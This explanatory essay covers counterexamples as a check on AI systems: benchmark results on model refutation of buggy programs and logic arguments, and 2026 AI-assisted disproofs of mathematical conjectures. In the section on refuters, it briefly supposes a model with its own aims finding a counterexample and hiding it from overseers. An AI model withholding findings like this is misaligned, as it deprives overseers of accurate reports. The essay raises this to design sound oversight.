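# Finding counterexamples as a way to check AI systems

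## What a counterexample is and why it helps an overseer

A counterexample is a single case that shows a general statement to be false. The number 2, for instance, refutes the statement that every prime number is odd. Mathematicians look for counterexamples to learn which conjectures to stop trying to prove, and programmers look for them to find bugs. Researchers in AI safety also use them for scalable oversight, in which weaker overseers supervise stronger AI systems. AI systems now write code and proofs that the people overseeing them cannot always follow, but a person can often check a counterexample without following the rest of the work.

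Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, give a definition that covers all of these uses. A claim has a set of conditions H and a proposition P, and it is true when

for every x, if H(x) then P(x).

A statement of this form is a universal claim. A counterexample to it is a case x\* for which H(x\*) is true and P(x\*) is false. One such claim is that whenever a number r divides the product of m and n, it divides m or n. A textbook page, UT Austin's *Proof by Counterexample*, refutes it with r = 12, m = 6 and n = 8, since 12 divides 48 but divides neither 6 nor 8. The triple r = 12, m = 6 and n = 7 is not a counterexample, because 12 does not divide 42, so H is false and the claim does not cover that case.

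### Forty successes and one failure

Euler noticed that the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, an observation that DeBenedetto and Rouse (2012), in *A 60,000 digit prime number of the form $x^{2} + x + 41$*, took as their starting point. The values run 41, 43, 47, 53, 61 and so on up to 1601. Someone testing by hand the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 up might well stop before the end of that run and believe it. At n = 40 the value is 1600 + 40 + 41 = 1681, which is 41². (The algebra shows why: n² + n is n(n + 1), which at n = 40 is 40 × 41, and adding 41 makes it 41 × 41.)

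After forty successes the tester knows that the first failure, if there is one, comes at 40 or later, but infinitely many cases remain and the successes do not guarantee the next one. According to the UT Austin page for students, a single example gives no information about whether a universal claim is true. That is logically right but a little harsh as advice, because passing a test that could easily have gone wrong is some reason for confidence. Once the formula fails at n = 40, no further success can make the claim true, not even the 60,000-digit prime that DeBenedetto and Rouse found by searching large inputs to the formula.

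One can sometimes rescue a refuted claim by tightening H. "n! is even for every positive integer n" fails only at n = 1, where the factorial is 1, and the claim for every n above 1 has a one-line proof. Euler's formula is harder to rescue because it fails for infinitely many n. *Euler's prime-producing polynomial revisited* shows that 41 divides the value whenever n is a multiple of 41 or one less than a multiple. It also fails at other n, such as n = 44, which gives 2021 = 43 × 47. Restricting the claim to n below 40 makes it true, but it then covers only forty numbers.

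The philosopher Karl Popper built an account of science on this asymmetry. He argued that no number of observations can verify a universal law, while one genuine counterexample falsifies it, so only predictions that could have turned out false count in a theory's favor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he separated this logic from scientific practice, where a single conflicting observation is never enough to falsify a theory. An apparent counterexample may come from a measurement error or a biased observer. Testing has to stop at some report that researchers agree to accept, and Popper compared that agreement to a jury's verdict, which a later court may overturn.

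### Finding and checking

Questions in mathematics and programming can often be settled by a concrete object that one can check directly, which is better than asking a jury to decide. Such an object is called a witness, and a counterexample is one kind of witness. For example, n = 40 is a counterexample to the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, because it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. Anyone who can multiply can confirm this without knowing how the number 40 was found. The checker is whatever decides whether a proposed counterexample is valid. It can be a program, a person, or a proof assistant, which is software that verifies every step of a formally written proof.

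Computer scientists have designed algorithms around this division of labour. *Certifying Algorithms*, by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, describes algorithms that return a witness with every answer, so that the user need not trust the program. Suppose a user wants to know whether the nodes of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no two linked nodes share a colour. A certifying algorithm returns either such a colouring or a closed loop with an odd number of links, which makes the colouring impossible. The checker can be much simpler than the program it checks, and according to *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, it is the only part that needs careful examination.

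Complexity theory studies how much computation problems require. It defines NP as the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short witness that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class coNP contains the questions where every "no" has such a witness. If H and P are both quick to check, "does this claim hold for every case up to a given length?" is a coNP question, because a counterexample is a short witness for "no". A true claim of this kind may have no short witness for "yes". Whether it always has one is the open question of whether NP equals coNP. Whether witnesses that can be checked quickly can always be found quickly is the P versus NP problem, which is also open.

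The standard example is satisfiability. Suppose someone claims that a logical formula with n true-or-false variables is false however the variables are set. A counterexample is one setting that makes it true. Checking a setting only requires substituting it into the formula, whereas trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, which is more than 10³⁰ when n is 100. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that the worst-case time for this problem is exponential. It was refuted in October 2026 (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*), when an OpenAI model found an algorithm for 3SAT, the version in which each clause of the formula has three variables. Aaronson (2026) gives the algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n), which grows slightly more slowly than an exponential.

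Nobody will use that algorithm to find bugs. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could hold a larger input, so for the hardest formulas of any practical size, the algorithm doesn't narrow the gap between finding an answer and checking it.

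The gap does close when P(x\*) is itself hard to decide. Sinha and colleagues work with incorrect programs from programming contests. Their checker runs a script to confirm that the input obeys the problem's rules (H) and compares the suspect program's output with that of an official correct solution (P). In one experiment they asked language models to find counterexamples without the official solution. Each model wrote a random input generator and a brute-force solution, which is a slow, simple program that ought to get the right answer. It then searched for inputs on which the suspect program and the brute-force solution disagreed. On average, 35% of attempts ended in an invalid counterexample. Of those, 14% broke the input rules and the other 86% came from mistakes in the brute-force code that replaced the official solution.

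For some properties, an overseer cannot confirm a counterexample just by running the program. If the claim is that a program stops on every input, a counterexample is an input on which it runs forever. An overseer who has watched it run for a week cannot know whether it will stop later, so whoever proposes the input also has to supply a proof that the program never stops on it.

### When the claim has a "there is" inside it

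Many claims have the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where R is some relation. One of the UT Austin exercises is the claim that for every positive integer there is a smaller positive integer. The number 1 is a counterexample because no positive integer is smaller than 1, and it is the only counterexample. In general, checking a counterexample x\* to such a claim means checking a new universal claim, that R(x\*, y) is false for every y.

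Sometimes a short argument is enough to show that a counterexample is valid. Consider the claim that every map can be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring countries always differ. The map of Europe refutes it, because Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg all border one another and so need four colours. A map of fifty countries with no such cluster might also be a counterexample, but it has 3⁵⁰ colourings, about 7 × 10²³, and someone given the map without an argument would have to search for one that works. Someone who doubts that the map is a counterexample can reply with a working colouring, which turns the dispute into a game of alternating moves. Theorists of debate between AI systems study this setting.

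A claim that something exists has no counterexample. For example, nobody can refute "this program contains a bug" by showing one input on which the program works.

### Three questions for an overseer

Much of what an overseer wants to know about an AI system fits the form of a universal claim.

| Question | A case x | H(x) | P(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this code right on every valid input? | an input | the input obeys the specification | the program's output is correct |
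| Is this proof free of false steps? | a step | the step occurs in the proof | the step follows from the assumptions and earlier steps |
| Does this model never do X? | a prompt, with the random choices made in answering it | the prompt is within the uses the claim covers | the response is not an instance of X |

Code is usually the easiest of these to check, since a computer can run it, provided somebody knows what the correct output is. A proof may have only fifty steps to search, but judging one step can be very hard when the proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose. Lakatos (1963) remarks in a footnote to *Proofs and Refutations (I)* that finding a mistake in an informal proof can take as much insight and luck as finding the proof, and mistakes have gone unnoticed for decades. Formal proofs avoid this problem because a proof assistant can check each step mechanically.

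Imre Lakatos was a Hungarian-born philosopher who applied Popper's ideas to mathematics. His essay is set in an imaginary classroom, where a teacher and pupils discuss another of Euler's observations, that a polyhedron with V vertices, E edges and F faces seems always to satisfy V − E + F = 2. The teacher offers a proof, and a pupil finds that one step fails for the cube, although the formula still holds for it. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample, meaning one that refutes a step in the proof. A global counterexample refutes the conclusion, and another pupil soon produces one, a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which V − E + F is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A third pupil objects that the hollow cube is a monster, not a polyhedron, and rewrites the definition to exclude it. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) points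 out, he differed from Popper in holding that something like the refuted thesis often survives in an improved form.

Both of Lakatos's ideas apply to AI systems. An overseer who learns that step 14 of a model's proof is false should reject the proof, but the theorem may still be true. A developer who hears that a strange prompt makes a model misbehave may answer that no real user would write it. This reply is monster-barring, an attempt to change H after the fact. It may be fair if the original claim covered more than anyone needed, or it may be an evasion. The only good way to tell is to have written H down before the search began. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Popper likewise demanded that scientists agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory.

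Claims that a model never does X often leave X vague. A checker can decide whether a response contains a particular password, but whether a response is manipulative is a matter of judgment. A counterexample to a vague claim may therefore be as hard to assess as the model's original behaviour.

### What the overseer gets from a refuter

A refuter is a model or program that searches for counterexamples to a claim. Sinha and colleagues worry that AI-generated work, including whole research papers, could overwhelm the people who would have to refute it, since producing a claim takes much less effort than refuting it. An overseer who uses a refuter only has to check the counterexamples it finds. Sinha and colleagues also expect models that are better at creating counterexamples to be better at checking other models' reasoning for errors.

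The overseer does not have to trust the refuter or understand how it searches. If the checker is sound, a mistaken or even hostile refuter can waste the overseer's time but cannot get a true claim rejected. This protection is unusual when the refuter is more capable than the overseer, because an ordinary argument from such a system might be wrong in ways the overseer cannot see.

However, a refuter tests the claim the overseer wrote down, which may be the wrong one. Suppose the claim is that a sorting program's output is always in increasing order. A useless program that always returns an empty list satisfies this claim, so there is no counterexample to find.

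A refuter's failure to find a counterexample does not prove a claim. The claim may be true, or the refuter may be too weak to find a counterexample. If the refuter is a model with aims of its own, it may also have found one and not reported it. How much evidence a failed search provides depends on the refuter's recall, which is the share of false claims for which it finds a valid counterexample. Random sampling can add a statistical bound on how often failures occur, but neither recall nor this bound establishes that the claim holds in every case. For example, a refuter that tested Euler's prime-generating formula, n² + n + 41, at every n from 0 to 39 would truthfully report no counterexample, although the formula gives a composite number at n = 40.

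## How well models find counterexamples when asked

Researchers measure a refuter's recall by collecting claims known to be false, asking a model to refute each one, and counting the valid counterexamples. Several groups have done this since early 2025. The tests draw on three abilities: telling whether a claim is true, producing a counterexample to a false claim, and recognising whether a proposed counterexample is valid. The results are easy to misread because a model can be good at one of these and poor at another.

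In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models a programming-contest problem and a program that might or might not solve it. The model had to accept or reject the program and, if it rejected it, write code that generates an input on which the program fails. On a test set of 1,046 faulty programs, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model used without tools, rejected 88% of the programs but found a valid failing input for only 11%. It probably had not located the bug in most of the programs it rejected, because on the harder part of another test set it accepted only a quarter of the correct programs.

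### REFUTE

REFUTE, which Sinha and colleagues released in February 2025, tests only the ability to produce counterexamples. It contains 324 incorrect programs that people submitted to Codeforces, a programming contest website, along with the problem each program was meant to solve.

The selection matters for reading the results. Sinha and colleagues began with 647 problems from contests held between January 2024 and January 2025. They dropped 152 that need special grading, such as those with several correct outputs, and 92 easy ones, where wrong programs tend to contain trivial slips. For each of the remaining 403 problems they chose one program that gave a wrong answer, leaving out programs that were merely too slow or used too much memory. They ranked the candidates by

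score = 10,000h + t + 10b,

where h is 1 if the program passed all the organisers' tests and somebody later found an input that broke it, t is the number of tests it passed before failing, and b is 1 if its author had a contest rating above 2000.

Sinha and colleagues then removed programs that were trivial to break. For each problem, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote a random test generator without seeing the wrong program, and the researchers ran that generator for up to a minute. They discarded the 58 programs, out of 403, that these tests broke. They also discarded 21 programs whose authors had planted an error that only one unlikely number would trigger, apparently as bait for other contestants. The median remaining program had passed 17 tests before it failed.

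The model under test reads the problem and the wrong program, then writes its own program, which must print an input that makes the wrong program fail within a minute. Writing a program lets the model build inputs far too long to type out.

OpenAI's o3-mini (high) did best, finding valid counterexamples for 8.6% of the programs, or 8.9% when the prompt included worked examples. DeepSeek-R1 found them for 5.8%, or 8.6% when it could run code up to ten times before answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, which do not reason at length before they answer, stayed below 5%. But Sinha and colleagues estimated that o3-mini could solve 48.7% of the same problems from scratch. They concluded that finding a counterexample to a subtly wrong solution can be harder for a model than writing a correct one.

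### How far to trust the comparison

Sinha and colleagues did not run the models on the problems to get that 48.7%. Codeforces rates problems and contestants on one scale, so that a contestant rated r should solve a problem rated p with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((p − r)/400)).

They put o3-mini's reported rating of 2130 into the formula and averaged the results over the problems in REFUTE. (Their paper prints 4000 in place of 400. This looks like a slip, since with 4000 even the lowest-rated model would have about a 17% chance on the hardest problem, yet its reported average is 6.6%.) A model's rating on other problems is only a rough guide to how it would do on these.

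How Sinha and colleagues selected programs is a bigger difficulty. They chose programs that were hard to break, but apart from dropping the easiest problems, they didn't select for problems that were hard to solve. We can partly correct for this. If o3-mini had broken all 58 programs that the random tests broke, its score would be about 87 out of 382, or 23%. That is still less than half of 48.7%, but it corrects for only one filter. Choosing the incorrect submissions that had passed the most tests must also have lowered the scores, and we can't tell by how much from the published figures.

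In another experiment, which doesn't depend on the estimate, they gave the models the correct solution alongside the wrong one. This should help if the difficulty is knowing the right answer, but o3-mini's success rate rose only from 8.6% to 9.3%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 5.8% to 4.6%. So these models were poor at using a correct solution to find an input that makes a wrong one fail.

When Sinha and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to write a randomised search, and let that search compare outputs with the official solution, the model found counterexamples for 15.1% of the programs. This was higher than its estimated solve rate of 10.8%. The models rarely tried random search unless the prompt told them to, so some of their weakness in early 2025 came from a poor choice of method.

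### Solving and refuting on the same problems

*Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured both skills on Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese programming site where users can submit inputs that break each other's accepted programs. Its benchmark, UOJ-Bench, has an easy set of 479 programs that the site's standard tests catch, and a hard set of 1,046 programs that passed those tests before a user found an input that broke them. These are the 1,046 programs that Qwen mostly rejected without finding a failing input. By the paper's count, REFUTE contains only 42 programs of the hard kind. UOJ-Bench also includes programs that fail by running too slowly, which were harder for the models to expose than programs that give wrong answers.

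With one attempt per program, Gemini 3 Pro found counterexamples for 61% of the easy set and 44% of the hard set. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B found them for 31% and 20%.

Xu and colleagues also split the hard-set results by whether the model had solved the problem itself. Gemini broke 59.7% of the programs whose problems it had solved and 29.7% of the others. Since its overall rate was 44.17%, the share s of programs whose problems it had solved must satisfy

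59.72s + 29.70(1 − s) = 44.17,

which gives s ≈ 0.48. Gemini therefore solved about 48% and refuted 44% on the same items. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives 19% solved and 20% refuted. The solve rates may even flatter the models, because they fell on more recent problems, a sign that the models had memorised some older solutions. The refutation rates stayed level over time.

So the large gap seen on REFUTE does not appear on UOJ-Bench. It is still unclear how much of that gap came from REFUTE's selection of programs, since the models tested on UOJ-Bench were also newer.

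Being able to solve a problem helps a model refute wrong answers to it, but models can often do one without the other. Gemini found no failing input for 40% of the wrong programs whose problems it could solve. Xu and colleagues also tested whether it could repair 216 wrong programs and find failing inputs for them. It repaired 42 for which it could not find a failing input, and found failing inputs for 37 that it could not repair. They suggest that some repairs come from recognising a familiar pattern. For example, a C++ program that computes (a − b) % m goes wrong when a is less than b, and the standard fix is to write (a − b + m) % m. A model can apply that fix without working out an input that makes a less than b at that line.

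### Scores in late 2026

Four months later, Deng and colleagues ran newer models on the same hard set. Claude Opus 4.8 found counterexamples for 67% of the programs and GPT-5.5 for 77%, again in one attempt and without tools. These scores are probably comparable with the earlier ones, because GPT-OSS-120B scored 20% in both studies. If anything, the newer task was harder, because Deng and colleagues, unlike Xu and colleagues, did not tell the models that the code was buggy.

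Deng and colleagues also built USACO-Judge, a set of 900 programs written for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests. A third of the programs are correct. On the harder part of the set, Opus 4.8 found counterexamples to 88% of the faulty programs and GPT-5.5 to 92%.

| Test set | Model | Refuted in one attempt | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFUTE | o3-mini (high) | 9% | 49%, estimated from ratings |
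| UOJ-Bench, hard | GPT-OSS-120B | 20% | 19% |
| UOJ-Bench, hard | Gemini 3 Pro | 44% | 48% |
| UOJ-Bench, hard | Claude Opus 4.8 | 67% | not reported |
| UOJ-Bench, hard | GPT-5.5 | 77% | not reported |
| USACO-Judge, hard | GPT-5.5 | 92% | not reported |

The later scores come from other collections of wrong programs, so they can't be compared directly with REFUTE's 9%. They do limit how far GPT-5.5's rate of solving problems can exceed its rate of refuting wrong programs. The limit is 8 points on the set where it refutes 92% and 23 points on the set where it refutes 77%, so a gap of 40 points, like the one in REFUTE, is impossible on either set.

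Extra attempts raise recall considerably. Xu and colleagues let Gemini 3 Pro try up to 100 times on each of 100 hard programs, and it found counterexamples for 93. They put the cost of 20,000 attempts with the much cheaper GPT-OSS-120B at about a dollar per program. At that rate, checking the roughly 100,000 programs that UOJ receives in a year would cost about $100,000, while running ordinary tests costs less than $500.

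Whether tools help depends on how the model uses them. On UOJ-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B did little better when it saw why its last attempt had failed than when it tried again from scratch. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gained much more from a sandbox where it could write and run its own tests before answering. Its refutation rate across both benchmarks rose from 16% to 41%.

All these evaluations use programs already known to be wrong. To see whether models could find new errors, Xu and colleagues took 5,060 programs that had passed all the standard tests and had no known failing input. They favoured problems where users had often found failing inputs for accepted programs. With repeated attempts, GPT-OSS-120B found failing inputs for more than 10% of the 5,060 programs.

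The newest models also raise false alarms. GPT-5.5 failed to accept 20% of the correct programs in the hard part of USACO-Judge. At that rate, a batch of 100 programs with 90 correct ones would produce about 18 false alarms alongside 9 real bugs. An overseer can filter out the false alarms by running each proposed input.

### Logic and mathematics

Logic allows a cleaner comparison between judging a claim and refuting it. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) uses short, generated arguments in a simple part of first-order logic, the formal language of "all", "some", "and" and "not". In one task, the model is given some premises and six candidate conclusions and has to identify which conclusions must follow. In another, it is given an invalid argument and has to produce a countermodel, a small imaginary world in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

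A countermodel is a counterexample to the claim that an argument's conclusion is true wherever its premises are. For example, the argument "every F is a G; a is a G; therefore a is an F" has a countermodel with two objects, 0 and 1, in which both are Gs, only 0 is an F, and a is the name of object 1. The premises are true there, but the conclusion is false. A program called a solver can check a countermodel.

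GPT-4o scored 86.3% on judging which conclusions follow and 10.0% on building countermodels. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.2% and 13.3%. Across all ten models tested, about 73% of the wrong countermodels were well-formed but did not refute the argument, usually because they made a premise false and so broke the conditions H in the general definition. The error counts imply average scores of about 84% for judging conclusions, 70% for a third task, translating sentences into logical notation, and 33% for building countermodels.

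Choosing from six options is easier than building a countermodel from scratch. But the gap disappeared with OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which scored 98.8% on judging, 95.3% on translating and 98.7% on countermodels. Such small domains leave little room for a search to go wrong, so this result is weak evidence of how well models handle harder claims.

Rabern and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on 100,000 countermodel examples. Its countermodel score rose from 0% to 23%, but it did not get better at judging conclusions, where its score went from 36.7% to 32.0%.

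*One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known! Counterexample-Driven Conceptual Reasoning in Mathematical LLMs* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CounterMath, the mathematics test most often described as being about counterexamples. It contains 1,216 university-level statements from four Chinese textbooks of counterexamples in algebra, topology, real analysis and functional analysis. The model has to decide whether each statement is true and explain why, which is a different task from finding a counterexample when asked.

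Most of the statements are true, so they have no counterexample. For these, the example in the textbook must serve another purpose, such as proving that something exists. The function |x|, for instance, is a counterexample to "every continuous function is differentiable everywhere", but it proves "some continuous function is not differentiable everywhere". A model can do well on statements like the second without refuting anything.

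Li and colleagues scored the verdicts by macro F1, which averages separate measures of accuracy for the true and the false statements, so a model that always answers "true" scores badly. Random guessing would score a little under 50. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 60.1 and GPT-4o scored 59.0. The best open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, scored 41.8.

Li and colleagues scored the reasoning by having GPT-4o extract the examples from each answer and compare them with the textbook's. 39.8% of o1-preview's examples and 38.9% of Qwen's fully matched, although Qwen's verdicts were far worse. A match doesn't establish that an example is valid, because nothing formally checks it, and a correct counterexample that works differently from the textbook's may not match. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) turned CounterMath into 1,058 formal problems, which makes checking easier. CounterMath's scores are also old,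 and its textbook exercises are very different from the research conjectures that AI systems disproved in 2026.

### Recognising a valid counterexample

When a claim is in ordinary language, a person or a model has to judge whether a counterexample works. Drucker and Mahowald (2026) studied this in *The Counterexample Game*, using definitions of 20 concepts, such as "a game is an activity done for fun". One instance of a model proposed a counterexample, another instance repaired the definition, and the cycle repeated. Against the definition of a game, a model proposed a professional poker player who is too stressed to enjoy playing. The definition fails because poker is still a game when the player isn't having fun.

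The study's two authors and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had produced, and accepted 32% on average. Opus 4.5 judged the same counterexamples and accepted 60%.

Comparing each person's verdicts with those of Opus gives 300 pairs. Opus accepted the counterexample in 84 of the 96 pairs where the person accepted it, but also in nearly half of the pairs where the person rejected it (96 of 204). For example, Opus accepted a children's make-believe game without fixed rules as a counterexample to a definition of a game that required rules. Four of the five people replied that such play is not a game, while Opus appealed to developmental psychologists and ordinary usage.

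The people are an imperfect standard, since any two of them agreed on only 57% to 78% of the cases. Opus agreed with their majority on 68%, which is within that range. But Opus stands out because in almost all of its disagreements with the majority, it accepted a counterexample that they rejected. Opus had also written the counterexamples it was judging, which may have made it more lenient.

The counterexamples got worse as the definitions became harder to attack. Even by Opus's lenient standard, 69% of its counterexamples to the original definitions were valid, but in the second half of a ten-round chain only 17% to 30% were. In chains of 50 rounds that mixed three other models, the rate fell from 48% to 9%. The definitions in those chains grew from 11 words to 95 but became no more accurate after the first few rounds. Drucker and Mahowald asked for a counterexample in every round, and the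 models kept supplying them even when they had no good ones. An overseer who has no checker should therefore let a refuter say that it found no counterexample.

### A fair comparison between confirming and refuting

None of these experiments settles whether models are worse at refuting claims than at confirming them. REFUTE and UOJ-Bench compare how well models refute incorrect programs with how well they write correct ones. Writing a correct program is a different task from showing that somebody else's program is correct.

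A fair test would start from pairs of claims that differ as little as possible, one true and one false. UOJ-Bench already has suitable material for this. Its hard repair set contains 216 wrong programs, each with a later version by the same author that is at least 95% identical and passes every test. The claim "this program is right on every valid input" is false for the earlier version and, as far as anyone knows, true for the later one. Researchers should choose the pairs before anybody tries to prove or disprove the claims, or they will repeat REFUTE's selection problem.

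Researchers should record how rare the failures are, for example as the share of random valid inputs that break each program. A claim that fails on half of all inputs tests very little of a model's ability to find counterexamples, but discarding such claims distorts the average score. In logic problems, researchers can set the rarity themselves. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* describes a generator of logical formulas that controls how many solutions each formula has.

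Equal effort means giving the model the same number of tokens, tools and attempts for every claim, with a prompt that doesn't reveal which claims are false. It also requires equal evidence. A refutation counts only when a checker accepts the counterexample, so a confirmation should count only when a checker accepts a proof. Otherwise a model can confirm every claim just by answering "true". This limits the full test to formal statements and claims with few enough cases to check them all. For other claims, researchers can compare only the verdicts.

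Three scores separate a model's ability to judge claims from its ability to refute false ones: the share of true claims it accepts (a), the share of false claims it rejects (b), and the share of false claims it validly refutes (r). A model that ignores the claims and answers "true" with probability q has a = q and b = 1 − q, so a + b − 1 is 0 for any q, while perfect judgment gives 1. The difference a − b measures a lean towards "true", and b − r is the share of false claims that the model rejects but does not validly refute.

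USACO-Judge comes closest to this design, since it has correct and faulty programs for the same problems, and it scores verdicts and failing inputs separately. On its hard part, GPT-5.5 had a = 0.80, b = 0.96 and r = 0.92. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B without tools had roughly a = 0.25, b = 0.85 and r = 0.22. It rejected most of the faulty programs, but its verdicts were only slightly better than guessing (a + b − 1 = 0.10). USACO-Judge differs from this design in that it has twice as many faulty programs as correct ones, does not match them in closely similar pairs, and lets a model accept a program without evidence.

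Both of those models leaned towards rejecting. In LogicSkills, models more often accepted too much. In 58% of the wrong answers about which conclusions follow, the model had picked the right conclusion but added others that do not follow. Either bias can look like skill when most items on a test have the same answer. A model that always rejects gets every verdict right on UOJ-Bench, where every program is faulty, and a model that accepts too readily loses few points on a test of mostly true claims unless the scoring corrects for this, as CounterMath's does. To check for bias directly, a tester can put each claim to the model twice, in separate conversations, once as "this program is right on every valid input" and once as "some valid input breaks this program". Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that often agrees with both is biased towards answering "true".

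## Conjectures that AI disproved and proved in 2026

The testers behind these benchmarks knew in advance which claims were false, but nobody knows whether an open conjecture is true, so a model working on one has to decide whether to prove or disprove it as well as find an argument. Models did badly on REFUTE in early 2025, but by August 2026 they had refuted conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Nearly all of their most famous results up to then were counterexamples. In the autumn, models also produced proofs that became about as famous.

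### Unit distances

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A square grid with neighbours 1 apart gives about 2n pairs, but a finer grid can give more. On the grid of whole-number points, (1, 8), (8, 1), (4, 7) and (7, 4) all lie √65 from the origin, because 1 + 64 = 16 + 49 = 65. Changing the signs of their coordinates brings the total to 16 points. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 therefore gives a typical point 16 partners at distance 1, or about 8n pairs in all. Erdős used this idea to get n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

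*An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (OpenAI, May 2026) announced sets of n points, for infinitely many n, with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ > 0. The conjecture allows exceptions at small n, so refuting it required an infinite family of sets and a proof covering all of them. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. At that value, the gain n^δ reaches 2 only when n is about 3 × 10²¹, so plotting points would not have revealed it.

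Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a sequence of ever larger number systems. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians give a shorter proof and discuss why people had missed the counterexample. Sawin points out that the natural calculation in any fixed number system only gives Erdős's bound, so there was no sign that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found the idea daunting.

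Few others had tried to find a counterexample. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, thinks most human effort went into proving the conjecture. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that experts like the nine would have found a counterexample in a similar amount of time if anyone had brought them together to look for one.

### The Jacobian conjecture, worked by hand

A polynomial map in three dimensions sends each point (x, y, z) to a point (P, Q, R), where P, Q and R are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near a point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map is locally reversible, meaning that no two points very close together land on the same point. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is that if the determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, the whole map can be reversed by polynomials.

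Mathematicians spent decades trying to prove this, according to a New Scientist report quoted in Human Progress' *AI Helps Disprove 87-Year-Old Mathematical Conjecture*. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Harvard posted a 216-character counterexample on X. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work leading to the map, as Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) note in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, their machine-checked confirmation dated 20 July. The mathematician Terence Tao gives the same map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026):

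P = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

Q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Three different points land on (0, 2, 0):

| (x, y, z) | xy | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, −16) | 0 | −16 + 16 = 0 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 5) | −1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −1 + 0 + 3 = 2 | 2 + 3 − 5 = 0 |
| (−1, 2, 8) | −2 | −8 + 8 = 0 | 2 − 24 + 24 = 2 | −2 − 6 + 8 = 0 |

So the map isn't reversible: someone who is given (0, 2, 0) cannot tell which point it came from.

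The determinant takes a little longer. Write u = 1 + xy and q = x²(u²z + y²(4 + 3xy)). Wherever x and u are nonzero, the formulas become

P = uq/x², Q = (u − 1 + 3q)/x, R = x(u + 1 − q)/u².

Take the determinant with respect to x, u and q, then multiply by x³u² to convert back to x, y and z. The result has three groups of terms:

(12q² − 4uq − 12q) + (2uq + 4q − 6q²) + (2uq + 8q − 6q² − 2) = −2.

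Everything except the −2 cancels. Since the determinant is a polynomial, it must also be −2 at the points where x or u is zero. The map therefore meets the conjecture's condition but lacks the property that would follow if the conjecture were true.

Tao also explains where the three points come from. Multiplying a linear polynomial as + bt by a quadratic one gives a cubic, such as st(s + t). This cubic can be split back into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, because the linear factor could be s, t or s + t. But a small change to the cubic moves its factors only slightly, so anyone who knows roughly what the linear factor was can recover it exactly. Alpöge's map is this multiplication written in different coordinates, with a = x, b = 1 + xy and the scale of the factors fixed. The point (0, 2, 0) represents st(s + t), and the three points in the table correspond to taking out t,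 s and s + t, in that order (the last with a minus sign).

Trying polynomials at random would almost certainly not have found this map. Three polynomials of degree seven in three variables have 360 coefficients in total, and these must be chosen so that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant are zero.

*Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) extended the construction to every dimension above two. The two-variable case is still open.

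### The August results

On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an internal version of its Astra model. In one of them, the model constructed a group that is not sofic. A group is a collection of reversible operations that can be combined, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if, roughly speaking, shuffles of a finite set can approximate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. Whether every group is sofic had been an open question since Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

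Another result concerned multicolour Ramsey numbers. If a line joins every pair of n points and each line has one of k colours, some three points must form a triangle of a single colour once n is large enough. Two colours can avoid this on five points, by making the sides of a pentagon red and its diagonals blue, but not on six. Replacing each corner of the pentagon with a copy of an existing colouring, and using two extra colours for the lines between copies, allows five times as many points. So k colours can avoid a single-coloured triangle on about 5^(k/2) points.

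Many people believed that growth of this exponential kind was the best possible. The new construction grows faster than cᵏ for every fixed c.

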